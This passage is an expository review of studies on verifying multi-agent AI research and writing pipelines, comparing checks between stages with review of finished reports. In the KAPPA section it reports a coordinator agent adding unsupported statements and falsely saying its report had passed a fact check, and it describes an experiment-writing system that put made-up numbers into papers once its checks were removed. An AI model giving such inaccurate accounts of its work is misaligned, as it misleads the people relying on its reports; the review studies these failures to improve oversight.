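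Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In one, a language model turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and in the other, a separate model made the changes. For content feedback, the plan cut OpenAI's break rate from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the separate reviser cut it to 10.7%. But the share of supported citations fell by 22 points with no remedy, 26 points with the plan and 30 points with the reviser. For DR Tulu, the plan prevented the loss of citation quality, while the reviser made the loss worse. Checking only whether the content had survived would not detect these citation problems.

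Fixing several problems at once caused less damage than fixing one at a time. Over repeated rounds, agents also undid earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests after its first revision, but only 66% of the cumulative requests after its third.

The simplest way to protect the draft during repairs is to limit how much the writer can change. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, the writer makes a small correction by resubmitting only the affected chapter, and software then reassembles the report. A text comparison can confirm that the other chapters are unchanged. The writer can still damage the chapter it resubmits, so the pipeline should compare the old and new versions sentence by sentence.

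The pipeline should then check every changed sentence against its source, including those the writer had no reason to change. It should look for deleted conditions, lost claims and moved citations. Mulakkayala and colleagues included a small check of this kind. It rejected rewrites that introduced numbers, dates or names absent from the source, and it checked the new wording for support. Of the 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed.

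A check after repair must also cover text the writer didn't change. If a repair limits a result to older patients in one chapter, the summary may still apply it to everyone. The pipeline should search for other uses of the same note and repeat the checks for earlier corrections, since a verifier can flag an error without the correction reaching the final text.

### Repairing the stroke sentence

The draft contains the sentence "the drug cuts strokes by 20%" with a working link to the trial, and the research notes describe the patients as adults. A verifier that reads the trial's page should find that all 1,200 patients were over 65.

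The repair has to restore the age limit: "In one trial of 1,200 patients over 65, the drug reduced strokes from 5.0% to 4.0%." This version also avoids implying that a single trial has settled the question. Changing "cuts" to "may cut" would make the original sentence less certain but still imply that it applies to patients of all ages. Deleting the sentence would remove a relevant result, and a new citation would not help because the trial is already the right source.

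The pipeline then needs to correct the note, or the error may return when the writer next revises the chapter. The false note also led to the section on treating younger patients, so the pipeline should either find evidence about those patients or delete the section. Comparing the section with its accurate dosing page might not reveal this problem. Finally, the pipeline should check that the summary includes the age limit and that the citation still follows the stroke result.

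## Checking between stages compared with reviewing the finished report

If a review of the finished report finds that the stroke sentence is missing the age limit, the note, the summary and the section on younger patients also need correcting. A gate that compared the note with the trial's page could have restored the limit before later agents wrote the summary and the section. How much gates add therefore depends on whether errors become harder to find as agents rework the text, and on how much later agents build on those errors.

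### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this directly and concluded that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their pipeline has four agents. The researcher extracts figures from companies' financial filings, the analyst calculates changes and ratios, the writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks whether the text is internally consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings.

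The pipeline answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about real filings. For each question, software changed two or three numbers in the researcher's output before the analyst received it, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the text because it contains no contradictions.

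In the first experiment, two detectors looked for the planted errors in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which had no sources and could only judge whether a number seemed plausible. The other was a numeric checker, which compared the text with the known answers, the evidence behind them, and the researcher's output before the software changed it.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by numeric checker | Found by either |
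|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came at the first handover. Stronger models were better at spotting implausible numbers in the researcher's output (87.0% for a large Qwen model), but a model without access to the sources can't tell that a number is wrong if it falls within the normal range for the company. Singh and Pawar report no false alarm rates for these models, so a model may have scored well partly because it flagged many numbers, including correct ones.

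The third experiment compared three versions of a pipeline running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no check. The second had an end check, in which fixed code compared the numbers in the finished report with reference values. The third had gates, which ran the same code after each of the first three agents, marked the wrong numbers and told the next agent to use corrected figures.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
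|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors with the correct value restored | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The 42-point gap between the end check and the gates is far too large to be chance. The harder question is what caused it.

### Why the product formula fails

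Singh and Pawar explain the result with a model in which an error changes form at each handover, from a raw fact to a calculation to a piece of narrative. At each of the *n* − 1 handovers between *n* agents, it has some probability *s* of escaping the gate. The probability that it survives them all is the product:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k$$

The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected survival rate of about 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to gates missing numbers that an agent had rounded or written in another format.

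The larger problem is that the formula requires each later gate to catch its usual share of the errors that earlier gates missed. The second and third gates fell far short of this, finding only five of the 85 errors that the first missed. The first gate flagged 261 of the 346 errors, and all three together flagged 266 (76.9%). Of the 179 errors that the second gate flagged, the first had already flagged at least 174.

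This means 23.1% of the errors escaped every gate, more than twice what the formula predicts. A smaller share, 16.2%, remained in the reports because agents also leave out some planted numbers, as they did with about 39% when there was no check. If the errors that escaped every gate disappeared at the same rate, 14.0% of all planted errors would remain, which is closer to the measured share than the formula's prediction is.

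The escape probabilities also exaggerate how hard errors are to catch in prose. Singh and Pawar conclude from the 0.893 that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable by the last handover. But by then most of the planted numbers were no longer in the text:

| Gate after | Planted errors still in that agent's text | Flagged, as a share of all planted errors | Flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
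|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a gate can flag a number only if it is still in the text. Under that assumption, errors became harder to catch in the writer's prose, but the gate still found more than two in five of them.

Singh and Pawar advise designers to prioritize the first gate and consider the third not worthwhile when resources are tight. The counts also cast doubt on that advice. At least 158 of the errors the first gate flagged were still in the analyst's text, perhaps because the analyst repeated the wrong number alongside the correction. After the second gate, the share of planted errors in the text fell from 70.2% to 24.6%. Over the same step without gates, it fell from 92.2% to 65.9%. Repeating the warning may have caused much of the drop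 after the second gate, even though that gate found almost nothing new. No arrangement had only one gate, so the experiment can't settle this.

### What differed besides the timing

Singh and Pawar describe the placement of the check as the only variable, but the gates also triggered corrections, while the end check ran after the last agent and only recorded errors. Because the end check left the report unchanged, the 2.3-point difference between it and no check must be variation between runs.

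A useful end review would send the report back for repair. In the first experiment, the numeric checker still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the last agent's output, so the information needed to catch most of them had survived the reworking. Suppose an end check flagged 43% to 78% of the planted numbers in the report, the range in the table above, and sent the report back to the writer, who removed every flagged number. Between 13% and 33% of the planted errors would remain, compared with 16.2% for the gates. This estimate favors the end check because it assumes perfect repair, but it shows how much of the 42-point gap could come from the missing repair step.

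The gates also had the reference values. In a real research pipeline, a gate has a source page at best and must find the number on it that a claim refers to. Singh and Pawar report that only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. This gives the share of flags that were wrong, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct values that were flagged. The number of planted errors caught was also 266, so the count of interventions may leave out flags on other numbers.

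All the errors were planted in the raw figures, just before the first gate. Natural errors enter throughout a run, and those that begin in the draft never pass through the early gates. The experiment therefore tests the first gate under the conditions most favorable to it.

The measure of survival is also narrow because it checks only for the planted number itself. A report that leaves out Boeing's false $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise calculated from it could count as free of planted errors. The model of a growing snowball is supposed to describe this kind of transformation, but the main result apparently does not count it.

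### Corrections that went missing

Catching an error did not guarantee a correct report. In 87 of the 266 cases where the gates caught an error, later agents removed the wrong number without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value from the source directly into the next agent's input.

They blame these gaps for most of the fall in internal consistency, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with gates. But the end check could not have improved any report, so those reports should have been as good as the ones with no check, which scored 4.16. That difference of 0.28 is larger than the 0.23 between no check and gates. The gates may have reduced quality, but the loss is no larger than the variation between runs.

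The evaluator scored the reports without access to the filings, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one that left something out. The scores are therefore poor evidence about whether readers would be better off.

### What the inspector can see

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied a verifier's access to the original material. Re-derivability is the extent to which an agent can rebuild the information it needs from the original problem. The experiment used 120 arithmetic word problems and a pipeline of four agents, which extracted the data, set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's output. Software added a false step and a wrong answer to the first agent's output.

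To see whether a verifier could repair the damage, they added an inspector agent. One version was blind, meaning that it could not see the original problem, and the other could see it. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Faulty pipeline | With blind inspector | With inspector that sees the problem | One model call, no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
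| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

Letting the inspector see the problem raised accuracy by 35.8 to 60.8 percentage points. With the two Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the result on any problem. In pipelines with no planted fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama, so a verifier without the source can make results worse or have no effect.

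Bu and colleagues also gave the original problem back to the pipeline's own agents, without an inspector. When all three later agents saw it, accuracy after the fault rose by 23 to 39 points. Most of the benefit came from showing it to the agent immediately after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens per question to a pipeline that used about 918. Replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the content, not the length of the prompt. Passing along every earlier agent's output did not help when there was a fault, because that history contained the false step.

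This strengthens the case for giving the verifier the source page in a research pipeline. The comparison has an important limit, because an arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about a stroke drug does not contain the trial's results. The nearest equivalent to the text of the problem is the page the research agent read, and Bu and colleagues did not test giving a verifier that page.

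The inspector given the problem also did about as well as one direct model call on three of the four models. It may have solved the problem again, in which case the rest of the pipeline added little. Bu and colleagues label the inspector comparison exploratory, and it covers only one type of fault and small open models with reasoning switched off. They varied the inspector's information but not the timing of its checks, so access to the sources could help a review of the finished report as much as a check between stages.

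### A separate critic at the end of the task

In coding, a review at the end has done better than checks during the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing verification in a harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and controls how it runs. The study used seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

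The designs fall into four groups. The first told the agent at the start to check its work, the second sent reminders during the run, and the third stopped the agent when it tried to finish and made it check itself. In the fourth, a separate model, the critic, reviewed the completed work. The critic started without the agent's conversation, but it had the task and access to the working files, and could run its own tests. It could not edit the files, but the agent received its findings and could make repairs before the system accepted the result.

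| When checking happens | Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | The agent | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points |
| Reminders during the run | The agent | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points |
| When the agent tries to finish | The agent | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |
| Before acceptance | Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

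These are averages over the seven models, whose results differed a lot. Including repairs, designs with the critic cost 13% to 25% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench Verified. Designs that rejected the agent's attempt to finish and made it continue cost about 50% to 75% more.

One task required a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. The agent tested its pattern and declared the work complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the pattern. On another task, the agent's self-check made the result worse because it left content from a deployment test in the finished work.

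Zhang and colleagues also tested 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as making a playable game. Raters preferred the critic designs to the baseline on these tasks by a net 13 to 24 percentage points, a larger margin than for the other groups tested.

This is encouraging for an end review that can inspect the work and return it. But the reminders asked the agent to check itself, while the end review used a separate critic, so the comparison changed both who checked and when. A separate critic might have done even better during the run. Coding also suits end review unusually well because a critic can run the finished program and get a clear failure, while no such test would reveal that a sentence in a report has lost its age limit.

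### Asking a few questions about a finished answer

DeepVerifier, the system behind *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, brings this approach to research agents. It reviews a finished answer in four steps:

1. A model summarizes the trace, listing the sources that the agent visited and what it took from each.
2. The model compares the summary with a list of common failures, such as relying on a secondary source or reaching a conclusion too early.
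3. It writes up to three follow-up questions that could confirm or refute the riskiest claims, such as whether a certain source really gives a certain figure.
4. Another agent searches for the answers, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

An answer that scores 1 or 2 goes back to the research agent with instructions for another attempt. The list of failures comes from 555 errors that two annotators marked in unsuccessful runs on a different set of questions.

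The main test used answers to questions from GAIA that require web browsing. The published percentages imply 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong:

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 (71%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| Without follow-up questions | 20 of 42 (48%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Without further searching | 6 of 42 (14%) | 0 of 48 |

Without the follow-up questions, the verifier tended to solve the whole task again and make the same mistakes as the research agent. Specific questions raised the catch rate considerably, but also the number of false alarms.

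The accuracy of an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 52% to 60% on the full set of 165 GAIA questions when it retried answers that the verifier had rejected. Accuracy peaked after four rounds and was slightly lower after ten. Later rounds fixed fewer wrong answers, while the verifier continued to reject some correct ones, which the agent then changed. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by only three points, from 29.5% to 32.5%.

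The gains are measured against the agent's first answer, so some may come from having more attempts. The answers are also short. A long report might contain 400 claims, and three questions would cover few of them.

The length of the input is also a problem. The runs used to build the list of failures averaged 8.2 million tokens, so DeepVerifier has to summarize the trace before reviewing it. A gate on a single research note can compare the note with the full page while reading only a fraction of that length, which is one of the better practical arguments for checking between stages.

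### Errors left after every earlier gate

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) illustrates what a final check can find after earlier stages have passed their own checks. It describes a set of agents that checks the proofs in statistics papers by translating them into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. One agent translates a statement, and another compares the translation with the paper before any agent tries to prove the statement. Later, an auditor repeats the automatic checks and reviews the proof. The coordinating agent writes a report for the paper's authors only after this audit.

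A separate agent, running on a stronger model than the coordinator, compares every claim in the report with the project's records. It found between 9 and 25 problems in each of 14 first drafts, 224 in total. She and Wang classify 14 of these as major, 77 as moderate and 133 as minor.

The major problems were statements that the records did not support. In one report, for example, the coordinator advised the authors to add an argument for a claim they had called "well known", although no reviewer had suggested this. In others, it attributed evidence to the wrong agent. The smaller problems included wrong line numbers and, in some reports, a statement that the report had already passed the fact check. The coordinator introduced all these faults when it wrote the reports, and none was in the proofs, so a perfect gate at every earlier stage would have missed them.

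The earlier gates also caught problems. For one proposition, the gate rejected the first translation partly because it relied on a false assumption that would have made the main theorem trivially true. If it had passed, the agents could have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement, and an accurate report of that proof would have matched the records.

The fact check compares the report with the records, not with the original paper, so it is like checking a draft against the research notes. It found 224 problems, which is strong evidence that a pipeline with good gates still needs a check on the draft. She and Wang give no catch rate or false alarm rate for the fact check, so we don't know how many problems it missed.

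### Final checks that break correct answers

Checking the finished answer can also do more harm than good. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries changes to an agent's harness, including different checks, and keeps the ones that improve results on a few practice tasks. The program tried several auditors that reexamined finished answers and kept none.

On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about long records of agents using tools, one auditor compared every answer with the raw records. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and breaking nine. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a statement that it could not confirm the answer.

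The program did keep several earlier checks. On AMA-Bench, the agent's software compared each note with its source when the agent stored it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it checked. A repaired note helps with every later question that uses it, and the check doesn't change finished answers. On LoCoMo, judging claims at the point where the agent combined its evidence gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 76% to 77% for judging claims in every answer or in none.

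The LoCoMo result does not isolate the effect of where the check was placed, because the best version also split only 12 questions into parts, while the other two split about 50. Its lead was also only four answers. In complete runs over two conversations, a version with two final auditors scored 82.2%, compared with 80.3% for the version that the program kept. Parashar and colleagues give more weight to the counts of repaired and broken answers, because a complete run mixes the effect of the auditors with everything else in the system. That is reasonable, but the higher score is still a reason not to dismiss final auditors.

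An auditor that checked only answers to questions about counts or the state of something did better on AMA-Bench, repairing six answers and breaking four. The auditors also used small models (GPT-4o mini on AMA-Bench and Claude Haiku 4.5 on LoCoMo) and rewrote answers themselves. Flagging a claim and requiring a quotation before anyone changes it might break fewer answers.

In a later test, Parashar and colleagues switched off the early checks and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. On UltraHorizon, in which an agent has to discover the rules of a simulated environment, scores fell from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100. This is good evidence that the early checks helped, but the researchers didn't test a version with the same checks at the end, so it doesn't show that the checks had to be early.

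Parashar and colleagues tested several reviewers of finished work on a harder version of Terminal-Bench, and their results also conflict with the coding results of Zhang and colleagues. One reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them did not change the result of any hidden test. The two studies used different tasks, models and instructions, so end review that works on one set of coding tasks may not work even on another set of coding tasks.

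### How to run a fair trial

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of when checking happens in a pipeline that writes long, cited reports. A fair trial would give the same questions to the same research agents and writer under four arrangements: checks between stages only, review of the finished report only, both, and neither. The verifier would use the same model and instructions in each, except for the description of what it is checking. The trial would also need to hold three other things equal.

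Equal access to sources matters most in this comparison. If a gate can compare a research note with the trial's page, the end reviewer must also be able to open the page as the agent saw it and know which passage each claim came from. Otherwise, an advantage for gates might only repeat what Bu and colleagues found about a blind inspector.

The end reviewer also needs the same power to send work back, including to the research stage. If it can only ask the writer for a revision, the writer can delete or weaken an unsupported claim but can't search for better evidence. Both arrangements should allow the same number of returns and include a check of the changed text afterward. This would remove the main flaw in the experiment by Singh and Pawar.

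Finally, each arrangement must have the same total computing budget for research, checks and repairs. Suppose gates check 100 research notes and then all 400 claims in the draft, and every check uses the same amount of compute. An end review of 400 claims should then get enough compute for 100 more checks, perhaps to check the riskiest claims twice. If a gate stops the pipeline from researching a false lead, the pipeline should be able to use the saved compute elsewhere. The arrangement without a verifier should use the same total on more research or another draft, because any extra work might improve a report.

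The trial would need natural errors, because their number and timing affect the result, and also errors planted at known positions. Researchers should plant errors at every stage, not only before the first gate, and include lost conditions and swapped citations as well as wrong numbers. Omitting the age limit from a research note in some runs and from the draft in others would be a good test. In each case, researchers should also look for effects elsewhere, such as an unneeded section on younger patients.

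The people who check a report's claims against the sources should not know which arrangement produced it. They should mainly measure how many unsupported claims remain, alongside how much supported content the report keeps. They should also count correct claims that a repair made wrong, because counting only successful repairs would make the final auditors in *Vestrum* look useful.

Detecting a small difference takes a large trial. Suppose 20% of planted errors remain after a review of the finished report and 15% remain after checks between stages. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 independent planted errors in each arrangement. Errors in the same report are not independent, because one bad note can affect several claims, so the real number would probably be higher unless comparing the same errors across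 arrangements offset this. Researchers should also run each question several times.

Researchers comparing the two methods should report results by the stage at which each error began, since an average could hide opposite effects. Checks between stages might remove more of the errors that begin in the notes, while a review of the finished report removes more of those that begin in the draft. Combining the methods could then be worthwhile even if each removes the same number of errors overall.

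## Removing the verifier from working research systems

Researchers can also measure what a verifier contributes through an ablation, in which they remove one component of a system, leave the rest unchanged, and rerun it on the same tasks. There are published ablations of the checks in PTAH, which writes long illustrated reports, and PANINI-DR, which answers questions. Both systems performed much worse without their checks. But the checks also led the agents to do much more research, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the checking itself.

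### How DeepResearch Bench scores citations

PTAH's ablation uses the citation measures of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, with a mix of topics based on real user queries. To check a report's citations, a language model lists every statement with the URL it cites, keeping only one when several give the same fact and cite the same URL. Software then downloads each page, and the model judges whether its text supports the statement.

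The benchmark calculates citation accuracy for each report and then averages the results:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

Here *T* is the set of tasks, $N_{u,t}$ is the number of distinct citations in the report on task *t*, and $N_{s,t}$ is the number of those citations whose page supports the statement they are attached to. A report with no citations scores 0. The benchmark also gives the average number of supported citations per task.

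This average gives every report the same weight, however many citations it has. Suppose one report has a single citation, which passes, and another has 40 citations, of which 10 pass. Citation accuracy is then 62.5%, although only 11 of the 41 citations (27%) passed.

Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and compared its decisions with those of people on 100 citations. The judge agreed with people on 96% of the citations they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. PTAH's evaluation used Qwen3-VL-235B instead because the reports contain images. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* does not compare that model's citation decisions with those of people.

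### PTAH without its verifier

Without the verifier, 14 of the 100 tasks failed during planning and another 18 during research, which left 68 finished reports. The paper mentions no failures for the full system.

| Version | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With verifier | 87.53% | 9.64 | 12.82 |
| Without verifier | 30.29% | 4.75 | 5.13 |

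These figures give a rough estimate of the number of unsupported citations per report. Without the verifier, 4.75 supported citations at an accuracy of 30.29% imply about 15.7 citations per report, of which about 11 were unsupported. With the verifier, the same calculation gives 11.0 citations, of which about 1.4 were unsupported. The full system made fewer citations per report but had about twice as many supported ones.

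The estimate is approximate because citation accuracy is averaged across reports rather than calculated from all citations together. Reports without citations also distort the estimate, since they lower the average but contain no unsupported citations. If a fifth of the 68 reports had no citations, for example, the estimate would fall from 11 to about 8.

The paper also tested three single-agent systems on the same language model, Qwen3-32B. Their citation accuracy was 37%, 41% and 61%, all higher than PTAH's without its verifier. This fits the idea that errors build up when agents pass unchecked work to one another. But the comparison is weak, because the single-agent systems averaged at most 2.3 supported citations per report and cited sources only because the researchers told them to.

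### What PTAH's result leaves open

The ablation removed all the checks together, so it does not show which of them mattered. Much of the gap may come from the rule that every cited address must match a page the run opened. Without this rule, the writer could invent addresses, and each would count as an unsupported citation. The paper reports that the single-agent systems often invented addresses. It does not report how many of the unsupported citations had invented addresses. Software could apply the same rule to a finished report if it had the trace.

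The result is good evidence that PTAH needs checking, but it does not show that the checking has to happen between stages, because no version checked only the finished report. The only single-stage ablation removed the refinement after drafting, and the paper gives no citation scores for that version.

The 68 finished reports are also a selected set, since tasks that PTAH could complete without a verifier were probably easier than average. The paper does not give the full system's score on the same 68 tasks. But selection cannot explain most of the gap in citation accuracy. If the full system's 87.53% is an average over all 100 tasks, the system must have averaged at least 81.7% on those 68, even if it scored 100% on the other 32. No similar limit applies to the number of supported citations, so selection could matter more there.

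The verifier's feedback also led the agents to search two and a half times as often. The additional pages from these searches may explain some of the increase in supported citations. They are less likely to explain the higher accuracy, since Onweller and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models made more tool calls. Testing a version with no verifier but the same number of searches would help separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra searching.

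Even with the verifier, PTAH's reports had few citations. Du and colleagues counted 111 supported citations per report for Gemini's deep research product in April 2025, compared with PTAH's ten. It may be harder for a verifier to maintain the same accuracy in a report with ten times as many citations.

### PANINI-DR without its evidence checks

Turali and colleagues removed PANINI-DR's verifier model and the code that checks whether each answer has valid citations and the required passages. They kept the planning, the research tools and the check on the type of answer. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, except for MoNaCo, where many answers are lists. MoNaCo is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are listed). Prompt tokens measure how much text is sent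 to the language model.

| Questions | Score with checks | Score without checks | Median prompt tokens with checks | Median prompt tokens without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (150) | 73.3% | 57.3% | 1.04 million | 0.45 million |
| FRAMES (200) | 79.5% | 69.5% | 125,000 | 35,000 |
| MoNaCo (200) | 0.583 | 0.517 | 288,000 | 47,000 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain on BrowseComp-Plus runs from 8 to 24 percentage points. The full system answered between 107 and 110 questions correctly in each of three runs, while the version without checks answered 86 correctly in its only run, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Unlike PTAH's ablation, this one also kept every question and counted missing answers as wrong.

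The evaluation's main limitation is that it scores answers rather than long reports. A right answer can rest on a faulty citation, and a report needs support for hundreds of claims. With the checks on, a program could recover 106 of the 110 correct BrowseComp-Plus answers from the saved evidence. Without them, it could recover 82 of 86. The checks led to more correct answers, but by this measure the evidence for correct answers was about as good without them. This measure is loose because it mostly looks for the answer's text in the evidence and does not test whether the passage supports the answer.

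### Checking or just more research?

On BrowseComp-Plus, the verifier model used only 2.8% of the full system's prompt tokens, or about 40,000 per question, while the research agents' searching and reading used 89%. Turning the checks on raised median token use by nearly 600,000, so most of the increase must come from the research that agents do after a rejection.

Nobody has tested whether PANINI-DR would gain as much by spending those tokens on research without checks. Turali and colleagues ran a competing system, SLEUTH, eight times per question and took its most common answer. This used 12% more computation than PANINI-DR but gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with PANINI-DR's 73.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

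Another experiment, however, weakly suggests that the checks add nothing when token use is similar. With the checks on but a limit of 80 turns per question across all agents, PANINI-DR used a mean of 0.44 million prompt tokens and answered 57.3% of the questions correctly. The version without checks had the same accuracy with a median of 0.45 million tokens. But a mean and a median are not directly comparable, and the limit stopped many investigations early, leaving 34 of the 150 questions without an answer. A system designed for the smaller budget might make better use of its checks.

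On BrowseComp-Plus, 40 of the full system's 110 correct answers also never passed the checks. They came from its fallback, a final attempt to answer from the collected evidence. Without the fallback, the full system's accuracy would have been 46.7%, lower than the 57.3% for the version without checks, but Turali and colleagues do not report how often that version needed the fallback.

### Removing one check at a time

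Studies of related tasks have removed individual checks. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in scientific papers for peer review. Removing its comparison with earlier literature lowered the share of the papers' problems it found by 14.6 percentage points. Removing its check of the experimental design raised the rate at which it wrongly accepted claims as supported from 6.8% to 12.7%. The two checks evidently catch different problems, so an ablation that removes all the checks at once would not show what each one contributes.

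In *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026), the most useful step was a second evaluation after a repair. Removing it lowered the F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 3.0 points, compared with 1.2 for removing a model-based check of support, 0.9 for fixed rules and 0.5 for a critic. The test had only 480 samples, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Recognizing emotions is very different from writing reports, but the result fits the evidence that repairs can introduce new errors.

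A check may also add little because another part of the system already does its job. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about medical images, whose combined score rose by only 1.8 points when its critic was removed. The paper suggests that the system was already correcting errors by revising its code.

Removing a check can even make the output look better. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The system normally checks the numbers in each paper against a record of the experimental results. Without this check, five of ten papers scored high enough for acceptance, up from three of ten, but a manual inspection found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no record. An evaluation based only on the quality score would have favored the system without the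 check, despite its made-up numbers.

*Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) gives a milder example, a system that drafts authors' replies to peer reviewers. Without the checkers, its coverage score rose only slightly, from 4.51 to 4.54, which the paper attributes to wordier replies. Coverage also rose in *FactReview* when the system ran without its check of the experimental design.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a more careful method. Its system rewrites a mathematical proof in a more structured form before checking it. Where possible, the ablations ran on the same stored outputs as the full method, so differences between runs could not affect those comparisons. Removing the step that compares the rewritten proof with the original reduced performance only slightly, and the paper describes this step as a small improvement for a fairly large cost. Researchers could test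 a research pipeline similarly by storing one set of notes and having the same writer work from them with and without a check on the draft.

### Early and late help from people

Liu and colleagues also varied when people intervened, which comes closer to comparing early and late checks. The early interventions covered the choice of literature, the hypotheses and the design of the experiment. The late ones covered the analysis of results, the draft and the final quality review. Each arrangement received the same guidance at the stages it covered, on the same ten topics:

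| When people intervened | Valid papers | Mean quality of valid papers (1 to 10) | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three early points | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three late points | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three points, both early and late | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| All six early and late points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early help made the experiments feasible, for example by cutting a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, but it did little to stop the paper from overstating its results. Late help improved the claims but could not supply evidence missing from the experiments. This supports helping at both stages, and the six-point arrangement did best.

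The last row of the table is puzzling, however. Quality fell by two points when people intervened at every stage, even though that includes the six best places to intervene. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to extra approvals that added noise without information. With only ten topics, chance is another plausible explanation, and in that case the smaller differences in the table mean little. The people also gave advice as well as checking facts, so a language-model verifier might not bring the same benefit.

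### What a stronger verifier costs

With its standard verifier, PTAH takes about 17 minutes on average to produce a report. With DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier, planning takes 853 seconds instead of 192, and research takes 1,408 seconds instead of 459. If writing and refinement took the same time, a report would take about 44 minutes. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* describes this as a trade-off between quality and efficiency, but it reports no quality scores for the stronger verifier. It also gives no times for PTAH without a verifier, so we don't know how much time the standard one adds.

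PTAH researches the sections of a report in parallel, so waiting time understates the amount of work. Running the same research agents one after another takes 1,328 seconds instead of 459. The total number of model calls and tokens is therefore a better guide to the cost of computation than how long the report takes.

The 2.3-fold increase in prompt tokens with the checks on may overstate the increase in computation, because PANINI-DR's agents often send the same text to the model again and the server can reuse it from its cache. In separate runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the server reused 66.5% of the input this way, but Turali and colleagues give no cache figures for the version without checks.

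### Whether the results apply to newer models

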